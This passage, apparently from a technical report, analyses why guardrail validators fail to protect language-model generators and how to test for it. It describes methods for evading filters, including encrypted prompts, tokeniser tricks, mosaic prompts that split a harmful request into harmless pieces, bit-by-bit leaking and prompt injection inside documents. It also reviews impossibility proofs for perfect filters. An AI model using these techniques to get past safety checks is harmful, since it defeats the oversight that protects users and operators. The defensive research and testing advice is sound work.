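The performance of specialised detectors varies just as much between tests. PIGuard missed nearly all the attacks in Liu's tool results at a 1% false alarm rate, but Waibl and colleagues found that it missed only 7.9% of the attacks in two public collections of prompt injections, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

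## When the validator understands less than the generator

When a guard model lets a jailbreak through, it has usually processed the same words as the generator and misjudged them. A validator can also miss an attack because it can't understand text that the generator can. This is more likely when the validator is small. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Peter Garraghan, who runs the security-testing company Mindgard, points out that most guardrails are lightweight classifiers trained on selected examples, while the generators they protect have learned from a much broader range of text.

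### Five gaps between validator and generator

Encoded text is the clearest example. A generator may have learned common encodings from its training text, or it may be able to run a program to decode them. A guard model often can't do either. As Bassani and Sanchez found with ciphers, it then misses harmful requests or flags almost everything in that form. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* described how researchers got encrypted instructions past the input checks of two commercial assistants, which decrypted them with their own code-running tools. One assistant also returned forbidden content in encrypted form, which got past its output check.

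Less common languages can cause a similar problem even when nobody intends to deceive. Guard models learn what to flag from labelled examples, and developers are unlikely to have many in Welsh. A customer who writes in Welsh may get a good answer from the generator and an unreliable verdict from the validator. Translating each message into English first would help, but it adds another model that can make mistakes.

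A validator may also accept less text than the generator. The Provenance NLI validator's default limit is 256 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters of English, while many generators accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. If a validator checks only the beginning of a long document, an instruction near the end reaches the generator unchecked. Checking the document in pieces mostly fixes this but causes more false alarms. A 100,000-token document makes 391 pieces of 256 tokens. If the validator wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 32% of harmless documents of that length. The validator may also still miss an instruction that makes sense only when the generator combines two distant passages.

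The validator and the generator may also use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Garraghan describes validators whose tokeniser discards certain unusual characters or merges them into one harmless token. The validator then classifies text that is missing part of the message, while the generator still receives that part. According to the interview, text of this kind got past the guardrails in Mindgard's study almost every time. A builder can prevent this fairly easily by removing the characters during canonicalisation and forwarding only the cleaned copy.

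Some validators check messages one at a time. "Now do the same for the other account" is harmless on its own, but its meaning depends on the earlier messages. An attacker can spread a request over several turns so that no single message contains all of it. Builders can avoid this by giving the validator the whole conversation, which many guard models accept, but the validator then has to process more tokens. In a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, checking each message once takes 4,000 tokens, while checking the whole history at every turn takes 42,000. A long conversation may also no longer fit in the validator's context window.

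| Gap | What reaches the validator | What the generator recovers | Does an output check get the plain result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | Characters with no recognisable meaning | The original message, if it can decode it | Yes, unless the answer is encoded too |
| Less common language | Words that were rare in its labelled examples | The full meaning, if it knows the language well | Only if it can judge the language of the answer |
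| Input longer than the window | The part that fits | The whole text | Yes, if the answer fits in the window |
| Different tokenisation | Text with some characters lost or merged | The missing part of the message | Yes, unless the answer contains such characters |
| Meaning spread over several turns | One harmless-looking message | The request that the messages make together | Only if a single answer contains the whole result |

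### What an output check adds

An output check runs after the generator has decoded a disguised request. If the generator answers in ordinary English, the output check doesn't have to decode anything itself. This is a good reason to have an output check even when the input check performs well.

An attacker can get round this by asking for the answer in a disguised form as well. The builder can then block any answer that the validator can't interpret. That would work for a bank's assistant, since few customers need encoded answers, but much less well for a programming assistant, because programmers regularly handle compressed data, encryption keys and other strings that look meaningless.

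Some answers are harmful only in relation to the question. If a customer asks in code whether a particular way of hiding money would work, the whole answer may be "Yes". An output check that receives only the answer can't detect any harm in it, and one that also receives the question can't interpret the question. The builder could have the generator restate each request in plain language before answering, and check the restatement, although a successful attack might also affect the restatement.

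An output check also comes too late to stop harm that an agent does through its tools. If a hidden instruction makes the bank's assistant send a payment, the final message to the customer may look normal. It is better to check the payment call, because however well the attacker disguised the instruction, the call must contain the amount and account in a form the payment system accepts.

Garraghan recommends monitoring both inputs and outputs and testing guardrails together with the generator and application they protect, because disguised text helps an attacker only if the generator can interpret it.

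### Why no program can judge every program

A larger validator, a longer window or better training data could narrow all five gaps, but several researchers have argued that such improvements can't close them completely. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with a generator that outputs computer programs and a policy that forbids programs with a certain behaviour, such as malware. They apply Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

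In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show that no checker can correctly classify every agent as safe or dangerous. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program p and then, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. The agent is dangerous exactly when p finishes, so a checker that classified all such agents correctly could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every program, so no such checker exists.

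Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, extend the argument to policies in general. They assume a generator that can produce every finite string of characters, and they call a check exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. An exact check exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy that forbids false statements of arithmetic, which is therefore called undecidable. For an undecidable policy, every check gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings, and every check that blocks all the forbidden strings also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

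Even if a validator makes infinitely many errors, a user may never meet one, because all of them could occur in strings longer than any generator will ever write. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. It rules out a guarantee that a validator is perfect, but it is consistent with a miss rate of one in a billion.

The theorem also assumes outputs of unlimited length. If the policy is a fixed set of strings and outputs have a maximum length, a complete list of the forbidden outputs exists in principle. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. But nobody could write the list by checking every output, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding whether an agent is safe remains very hard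 even with limits on its context and running time. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow.

This result also concerns the hardest cases. Engineers regularly solve ordinary problems in the same class when they check chip designs. An attacker might construct a hard case, as malware writers do, but a builder can refuse to run any program the validator can't analyse, accepting the risk of blocking a safe program rather than the risk of running a harmful one.

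Checking actions as they happen avoids much of the difficulty. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of harmful actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it takes effect. The guarantee covers only the ban as written. To enforce the bank's rule on saved accounts, the monitor can wait for the payment call and check the account number, without having to predict whether a program will ever break the rule.

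### Answers in code and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument applies to outputs of limited length. They reason that if an answer is forbidden in plain text, an encrypted copy should be forbidden too when the recipient can decrypt it, since the recipient ends up with the same information. But a user could set up a code with the generator in which "Your balance is £40" stands for any forbidden answer. Without information about which codes the user knows, a check can't rule this out for any output. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the check must either permit everything or forbid everything.

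The proof requires a check to treat any answer that could be a coded message as if it were one. A builder who accepts some risk doesn't have to follow that rule. The proof also requires a generator that can apply the user's code accurately. Glukhov and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 often couldn't do this, but that models with tools for running programs might. The user also has to explain the code to the generator, and an input check could find that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover a check that examines the input and output together.

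In their most extreme example, a generator that may give only two answers can still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time, with one answer meaning 0 and the other 1. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. If the generator can choose among 1,024 permitted answers, each answer carries ten bits, and the attacker needs only 800 questions. An ordinary paragraph can carry far more. A limit on the number of questions therefore protects a system with a few fixed answers much better than one that writes freely.

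A third argument, which does not rely on code, is that a user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Encrypting a file is an ordinary task, and so are the program's other functions, so a check that receives them one at a time may correctly judge each one harmless. Checking outputs has no advantage here, because no single output contains the whole program. Franco and Gershenson similarly conclude that two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

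How serious this is depends on what the user already knows. Anyone can build a forbidden text from single letters, but only if they already know the text. A skilled programmer who can divide the work into harmless parts and recombine them gets some help from the generator, while a novice may not know what to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend judging the risk case by case. They also note that a novice might be able to get the generator to plan how to divide the work. Checking all of a user's conversations together would make the parts easier to connect, although an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

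### A filter with less time than the generator

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a validator that, like most, has less computing time than the generator. Its main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a chosen amount of computing. The sender can make a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes many steps that must be done one after another, so using more computers doesn't speed it up.

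The best-known version uses repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, then chooses a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n.

With n = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, someone who doesn't know the primes has to start from 2 and square ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 55 each time: 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16. The sender knows that 55 is 5 × 11, and that powers of 2 therefore repeat after (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 steps. The sender can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after dividing by 40, which is 24, and compute 2^24 mod 55 to get the same answer, 16. This shortcut saves little here, and anyone can factor 55. But when n is hundreds of digits long and t is in the billions, the sender still needs only a few thousand multiplications,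 while everyone else needs billions.

In the proof, a program writes harmless prompts, using random bits to choose between possible words. The attacker replaces those bits with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The generator recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the generator doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution both the puzzle and the encrypted request look random. The filter must therefore either miss the attack or block harmless prompts as often as it blocks attacks.

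The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the generator and has no access to its internal workings, so the theorem does not cover classifiers that read a generator's internal states. There must also be a wide variety of innocent prompts that can carry the hidden bits.

The generator is the most artificial part of the proof. Ball and colleagues construct it for that purpose and accept that its behaviour may seem contrived. They show that there is a generator no fast prompt filter can protect, but developers don't normally train a chat model to look for hidden bits in a customer's choice of words. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts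 had regarded as theoretical. That precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning, but neither shows that any commercial generator has this weakness.

A builder could also give the validator as much computing time as the generator. Ball and colleagues object that such a validator would itself need checking, and that the builder might as well use it in place of the generator. Their objection is persuasive when the validator checks every message, but less so when a bank runs a slow check on a few large payments, where the extra computing time may be worthwhile.

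The theorem applies only to prompts. If the generator answers the hidden request in plain English, an output check does not have to solve a puzzle to recognise a harmful answer. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output checks, which holds even for checks that run longer than the generator, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise. They say that when harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding clients with certain characteristics. In the proof, the harm depends on a puzzle hidden in the answer that no efficient filter can solve.

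Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter that rewrites prompts, instead of only accepting or rejecting them, fails if the attacker can hide the request in a way that survives the edits. Hiding bits in the choice of words would not be enough, because rewriting would destroy them. The proof borrows from watermarking, which marks generated text so that its origin remains detectable after editing. They add that fully provable watermarking is not yet possible, so this result depends on more assumptions than their theorem about ordinary filters.

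### A proof about every finite set of guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) makes the broadest claim. A news release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Apostol Vassilev is a scientist, presents the paper as a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can defeat it. Vassilev builds on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Chaitin's version concerns the length of computer programs.

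The proof takes a prompt x that the policy forbids and considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a successful proof, then outputs the prompt. This program must contain n, but even n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits and still outputs x, which contradicts the proved statement. So the checker can never prove such a statement.

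However, the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that can output the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, so a validator never needs to prove it. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "loan". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the proof applies, yet a simple pattern matcher enforces the policy without error. The search program in the proof even goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a program can list them. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that conclusion needs a further argument that the proof doesn't supply.

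The conclusion may still be correct for policies about meaning. Glukhov and colleagues and Amer and colleagues both give arguments that support a version of it, with the limits already described. The claim also needs a condition, because no prompt can get past a validator that blocks every prompt. The theorems of Amer and colleagues include such a condition, because an exact check must also pass everything the policy permits.

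Vassilev extends his proof to generators with a limited context window. He adds, correctly, that these windows are too large for anyone to test every prompt that fits in them. This is a good reason not to treat a test as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a successful attack exists for every validator.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses a related method to show that, for any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation, there is a level of complexity above which it can't certify behaviour even when that behaviour complies with the policy. A validator that lets through only what it can certify would therefore raise false alarms rather than miss violations. The paper suggests attaching a proof to each case, so that the verifier only has to check the proof rather than find one.

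### Raising the cost of an attack

None of these proofs shows that attacks are easy to find. Vassilev says his own proof gives attackers no method for finding them, and his practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends that companies search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

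If each attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds independently with probability q, a success costs c / q on average. For example, if an attempt costs 1p and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs 10p. If the builder cuts the success rate to 0.1% and closes accounts so that each attempt needs a new one costing £2, a success costs about £2,000. The defence is still imperfect, but an attacker hoping to steal £500 would lose money on average.

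The calculation is too favourable to the builder if attackers learn from their failures, because their later attempts will succeed more often. Closing accounts has no effect on an attacker who practises on a downloaded copy of the validator. Attackers can also reuse what they find, so an attack that costs £2,000 to discover and works on 1,000 customers costs £2 per victim. Vassilev warns that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon use it on others that share it, so a quick update can matter as much as a low miss rate.

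Cost is also a weaker deterrent when the attacker isn't after money, or when a single success would be disastrous. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies about meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker, instead of requiring that a system never produce something. For the bank, that could mean tolerating one miss rate for rude answers and a much lower one for instructions on laundering money, with an exact rule on which accounts can receive a payment.

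## Weaknesses that the validator shares with the generator

Building a validator from the generator's own base model can close many of the gaps between them, because both can then process the same languages and encodings. But the validator may also misinterpret the same text in the same way. An attacker then needs only one input to defeat both, and the validator adds little protection even if it did well when tested separately.

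A shared base model is only one reason the generator and validator can fail together. They may have learned from the same safety examples, or both may mistake content for instructions. They may also rely on the same false document, or receive text that an earlier program has damaged. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, buying the validator from another company may avoid the problems of a shared base model, but it doesn't prevent both models from relying on a false document.

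In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) draws similar distinctions for software development, where language models now write code, review it and look for flaws in it. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for independent checking, defines independence by technical approach, management and funding. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. The paper's central claim is that models in all three roles fail together, but Ghanem calls this a hypothesis and supports it mostly by argument.

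### A common base model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the expensive stage, the model learns from a huge amount of general text. In post-training, it learns from a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Meta made the validator Llama Guard 3 8B from its popular generator Llama 3.1 8B, so the two models differ in post-training but share the same pretraining.

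Suppose a bank's rules require staff approval for payments "outwith the UK", and the pretraining text rarely contained "outwith", a Scottish word for "outside". A generator that misreads the phrase as "within the UK" will tell a customer that a payment to France needs no approval. A validator built on the same base model may misread the rule in the same way and pass the answer.

The best evidence that ancestry matters comes from an experiment modelled on studies of human twins. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used three one-billion-parameter models for each of 25 collections of pretraining text. The three models differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. The researchers gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different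 order for each copy, producing 150 models in total. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

Models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost exactly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984 after correcting for chance variation in 20 responses. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text and 0.779 for models trained on different text. When the researchers repeated one run with its original seed, the correlation was only 0.844, so even an attempt to recreate a model produced noticeably different weaknesses.

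All these correlations are high partly because some jailbreaks defeat nearly every model. To remove that effect, Chang and colleagues took 1,212 prompts that combine known jailbreak templates with a fixed list of requests, and subtracted the average strength of each template and each request. The remaining differences still correlated at 0.946 between models from the same run, but at only 0.421 between models from different runs on the same text.

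A builder who wants to avoid a common ancestor should therefore check whether the two models share a pretraining run, rather than a brand name. Different sizes of a model usually come from separate runs, so a guard model made from an eight-billion-parameter model may have less in common with a generator nine times larger than their shared family name suggests. This is an inference from small models, as the largest in the study had one billion parameters. The study also tested chat models that refuse requests, not guard models that classify them. Its refusal labels came from WildGuard, which often missed refusals, but models from the same run still agreed more closely when the researchers themselves labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models.

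Some evidence comes from larger models. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that prompts crafted against one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B had moderate but consistent success against other versions. In Young's test, some guard models answered requests, which also suggests that some of the base model's behaviour survives the extra training.

But shared ancestry can't explain every attack that defeats both a generator and a validator. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that attack prompts developed with Llama 3.1 8B got past four validators about 82% of the time on average. If ancestry were the main cause, the two versions of Llama Guard in the test should have done worst, but Text Moderation, one of the two OpenAI moderation services tested, had the highest miss rate.

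One likely explanation is that these prompts were stronger. Llama 3.1 8B resisted more attacks than most of the other models in the study, so a prompt had to be better to defeat it. The prompts that succeeded also worked best on commercial models from other companies. Text Moderation, the older of the two services, may have done badly because it has no category for advice on crimes such as fraud and hacking, which many of the test requests involve. It might have passed those requests in plain English too.

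A tester could check whether a guard model misses attacks because it is related to the generator they defeat or because the attacks are strong. The tester would collect one set of attacks that defeat Llama 3.1 8B and another set that defeat an unrelated generator, then run both sets on Llama Guard and on a guard model related to the other generator. If one set is simply stronger, both guard models will miss more of it. If the relationship matters, each guard model will do relatively worse on the attacks that defeat the generator it is related to.

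### Similar mistakes without a common base

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public comparison of language models. Each question had three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. Among 349 models on Hugging Face, with up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

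With other factors held equal, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points in the Hugging Face data and 2 points in the Helm data. A shared architecture added about 8 points in the Hugging Face data, the only set for which the researchers had that information. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

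Company names don't reliably show whether two models are related either. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A builder who used one as the generator and the other as the judge, expecting independent judgments, would have got nearly identical ones.

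Shared errors matter when a model judge checks answers against its own knowledge. Consider a judge that accepts an answer only if it would have given the same one. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, and chooses among three wrong options at random, it will accept about 17% of the generator's wrong answers. If the two models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, it will accept 30%. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when they didn't know them.

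Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the same idea with written answers. They first measured how similar each pair of models was on multiple-choice questions, using a score called CAPA:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often the two models would agree if each picked options according to its own probabilities, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose each model gives the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.6. Independent models would agree on the correct option 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time and on a wrong one 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.053 of the time, so c_exp is about 0.413. If c_obs is 0.65, the score is (0.65 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.40. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum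 is 1.

The researchers then had nine judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

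Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. They don't know why. A better judge may therefore give less extra protection than its accuracy suggests. In the earlier example, a judge that was wrong on half of the generator's mistakes, and picked a wrong option at random in those cases, accepted about 17% of wrong answers. A judge that is wrong on only a quarter of them, but picks the generator's wrong option in 60% of those cases, accepts 15%.

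Neither study included an attacker, and most of the evidence comes from exam-style questions with one correct answer. Goel and colleagues add that their results are correlational and don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. The findings apply most directly to an output check that judges whether an answer is true, and much less to a guard model that looks for dangerous requests. A builder can test whether a particular judge shares the generator's mistakes by giving it wrong answers from the generator and equally plausible wrong answers from other models, then checking whether it accepts more of the generator's. People need to decide in advance which answers are wrong.

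### Overlapping safety data

Developers often train generators and guard models on the same public collections of harmful requests and refusals. WildGuardMix, the collection used to train the guard model WildGuard, also supplies 50,000 of the 110,800 safety examples in Tülu 3, a public set of post-training data for generators. If an application combines a Tülu 3 generator with WildGuard, both models learned partly from the same examples.

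A subject that is missing from shared training data can become a weakness in both the generator and the guard model. Suppose a bank forbids its assistant to give personal investment advice, but every training example of such advice concerns company shares. The generator and the guard model might both fail to recognise "Which pension fund should I pick?" as a request for investment advice. Ghanem points out that models that share training data are also exposed to the same poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a public collection.

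Chang and colleagues measured the effect of safety data by replacing all of Tülu 3's safety examples with the same number from other public collections. They held the number of refusals of harmful prompts constant and changed nothing else in the training. The table shows how closely pairs of models, all pretrained on the same text, agreed on which jailbreaks worked.

| | Same safety data | Different safety data |
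|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.985 | 0.558 |
| Different pretraining runs | 0.814 | 0.470 |

Changing the safety data reduced the correlation much more than changing the pretraining run did. The same pattern appeared with two other collections of pretraining text. Models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety data correlated at 0.553 and 0.578, while models that shared safety data but came from different runs correlated at 0.835 and 0.839.

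A guard model and a generator from the same base normally have different safety training, so the right-hand column is closer to their situation. In that column, a shared pretraining run adds only 0.088 to the correlation, about half of what it adds when the safety data is the same. Building the guard on the generator's base model is still a disadvantage, but the main figure of 0.984 overstates it.

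The replacement data also lacks the 10,087 refusals of harmless prompts found in Tülu 3's examples, so some of the fall in correlation may come from teaching the models to treat harmless requests differently, not from using different examples. The test compared only two sets of safety data on small chat models. Its results make overlapping data a plausible but unproven cause of the weaknesses that guard models share with generators.

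A developer could test whether it matters that a guard model shares training data with the generator by training two copies of the guard from one base, one on the generator's safety data and one on other data with a similar mix of subjects and labels. The overlap matters if the copy trained on the generator's data misses more of the attacks that defeat the generator but does equally well on attacks that defeat an unrelated model. Most builders can't run this test because the training data is private, as it is for Qwen3Guard, but they can ask the vendor which public collections it used.

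### Instructions inside the content

A language model receives its instructions and the text it has to process as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where the text begins and ends, but the model has only learned to respect them, which doesn't guarantee that it will. A generator asked to summarise a document can therefore follow an instruction inside it, and so can a model judge asked to check the document.

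An instruction in innocent text can mislead both the generator and the validator. Suppose a customer asks for an English summary of a letter that ends "Please reply in French". The generator writes the summary in French. A model judge that also has the letter in its prompt then checks whether the summary is in the right language, and answers "Oui". A program that expects "yes" or "no" can't use this verdict, and if it treats unreadable verdicts as a pass, the French summary reaches the customer.

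The validator and generator can share this weakness without a common base model or common safety data, because developers train nearly all general-purpose models to follow instructions. A judge from another company may react to different wording, but it has the same general weakness. In Pham and colleagues' test of Clio, a user's request to preserve a name influenced a later summary, which showed how easily an instruction can affect a model it wasn't meant for.

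McCauley and Schulz (2025) reported in *Same Model, Different Hat* that a single input could mislead both the generator and the model judge in OpenAI's Guardrails framework when both were the same kind of model. This shows that joint failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. The generator and judge have different tasks and prompts, so an input that misleads one won't necessarily mislead the other, and an attacker may have to write text that works on both.

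A builder can make the problem worse by using the same prompt template for the generator and the judge. If the template doesn't clearly mark where a document begins, neither model gets that information. Ghanem recommends auditing the configuration and planting harmless test instructions, known as canaries. A tester could take some ordinary documents, add a request to use a particular word, and record whether the word appears in the generator's answer and in the judge's explanation. If both models tend to obey the same canaries, they share this weakness. Replacing the judge with a small encoder classifier that can't follow instructions should then make joint failures less common, even if the classifier has other faults.

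### One false document for both layers

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation: they search a collection of documents and give the generator the passages they find. The entailment model then uses the same passages as its premise, so a single false page can defeat both layers. Someone may have planted the page, or it may be out of date, like the bank terms with the old closing fee.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured this failure in the generator, using 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Without any documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then gave each model three passages per question and counted how often it abandoned a previously correct answer. The correct passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones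 in a similar style.

| False passages, out of three | GPT-4o: correct answers abandoned | Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Both models gave up more than half of their correct answers when every passage was false. But they also gave up about 40% with passages from Wikipedia, so the false passages raised the loss by 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatic search for Wikipedia passages sometimes returned incomplete or irrelevant text.

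False passages changed the wording of GPT-4o's wrong answers more than their number. Yigit-Sert rated each answer by hand as 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral or 2 for assertive wording. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.607 points higher with three false passages than with three correct ones. Because the scale ends at 2, its wrong answers with correct passages averaged less than 0.4, so most of them were hedged. The number of questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly without hedging therefore rose from at most 11 of the 74 to at least 34. These are one researcher's ratings of a small sample, but they suggest that false passages led GPT-4o to give confident wrong answers in place of hedged ones.

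Yigit-Sert didn't run an entailment check on the answers, so the argument about the validator is an inference from how entailment models work. Even an accurate entailment model unrelated to the generator would label a claim copied from a false passage as supported by that passage.

A mixture of true and false passages may be even harder for the validator than for the generator. GPT-4o usually kept its correct answers when one of three passages was false, abandoning only three more than when none were. But when it does repeat the false claim, a validator that looks for the closest passage will probably choose the false one, because its wording is the most similar, and the two correct passages will not affect the verdict. A validator that also checks for contradictions among the retrieved passages could detect the conflict, though not if all of them are false.

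To find out whether the generator and validator both failed because they relied on the same evidence, a tester can learn more by changing the evidence than by changing the model. The tester can check the same answer twice, once against the retrieved passages and once against a copy of the facts that the attacker can't edit. If the answer passes only against the retrieved passages, one of the retrieved documents is probably false.

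### A faulty step before both layers

Two unrelated models can fail together if the same program prepares their input. Suppose a bank translates customers' messages into English before sending them to the generator and the validator. If the translation turns "Don't cancel my card" into "Cancel my card", the generator will propose a cancellation and the validator will find that the tool call matches the request, and both outputs will be correct for the translated text.

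Claim splitting creates a similar risk in entailment checks, because the entailment model checks only the claims that the splitting model returns. Suppose the generator writes "Your transfer will arrive on Monday, and there is no fee", and the splitting model returns only the claim about Monday. If there is a fee, the validator can't catch the mistake. The minimum rule doesn't prevent this. It rejected the earlier ten-claim answer because of one invented claim, but if the splitting model omits that claim, the lowest score becomes 0.98 and the answer passes.

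A splitting model related to the generator might be especially likely to drop the claims that the generator gets wrong. If both models treat "there is no fee" as a routine phrase, the generator may add it without support and the splitting model may leave it out as unimportant. This is plausible, but it is not a measured result. The closest category in Ghanem is a shared toolchain, in which one configuration flaw appears in every role. The earlier comparison of reviewers' comments showed that splitting can lower accuracy, but it did not show that related models drop the same claims.

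To measure how often the splitting step drops claims, a person would have to list every claim in a sample of answers, mark the false ones, and check which claims are missing from the program's output. If a splitting model related to the generator dropped 6% of false claims but 2% of true ones, while an unrelated model dropped 2% of both, that would support a shared weakness. If both models dropped true and false claims equally often, the validator would still miss the dropped false claims, but the relationship between the models wouldn't be the reason. For the translation step, a tester can give both layers the original message and see whether both still fail.

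### Which validators share which weakness

The table shows which weaknesses each kind of validator can share with a generator.

| Validator | Common base | Safety data | Instructions in content | False document | Faulty earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | No | No | No | Only if its rules use that document | Yes |
| Named-entity recogniser | Rarely | No | No | No | Yes |
| Entailment model | If made from the generator's base | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
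| Guard model | If made from the generator's base | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| Model judge | If it has the generator's base | Often | Yes | If it checks against that document | Yes |

Changing the vendor mainly affects the columns for a common base and safety data, but it doesn't always remove either. Ghanem notes that models from different vendors usually have overlapping pretraining text. Hand-written rules avoid the blind spots of learned models, but only for the faults they cover. A pattern matcher that looks for card numbers isn't misled by a false page about closing fees, but it doesn't check fees.

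A pattern matcher shares no training with the generator, but it processes the same message. If a cleaning step deletes part of the message before either layer receives it, both work from the damaged copy. An attacker can also combine unusual formatting that gets past the pattern matcher with a separate jailbreak for the generator, so that both layers fail on the same input for unrelated reasons.

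## Measuring whether two layers miss the same inputs

To measure how often two layers fail together, builders have to run both on the same attacks and count how many get past both. They can't infer this from a shared weakness, and layers with nothing in common can still miss the same attack.

### The joint miss rate

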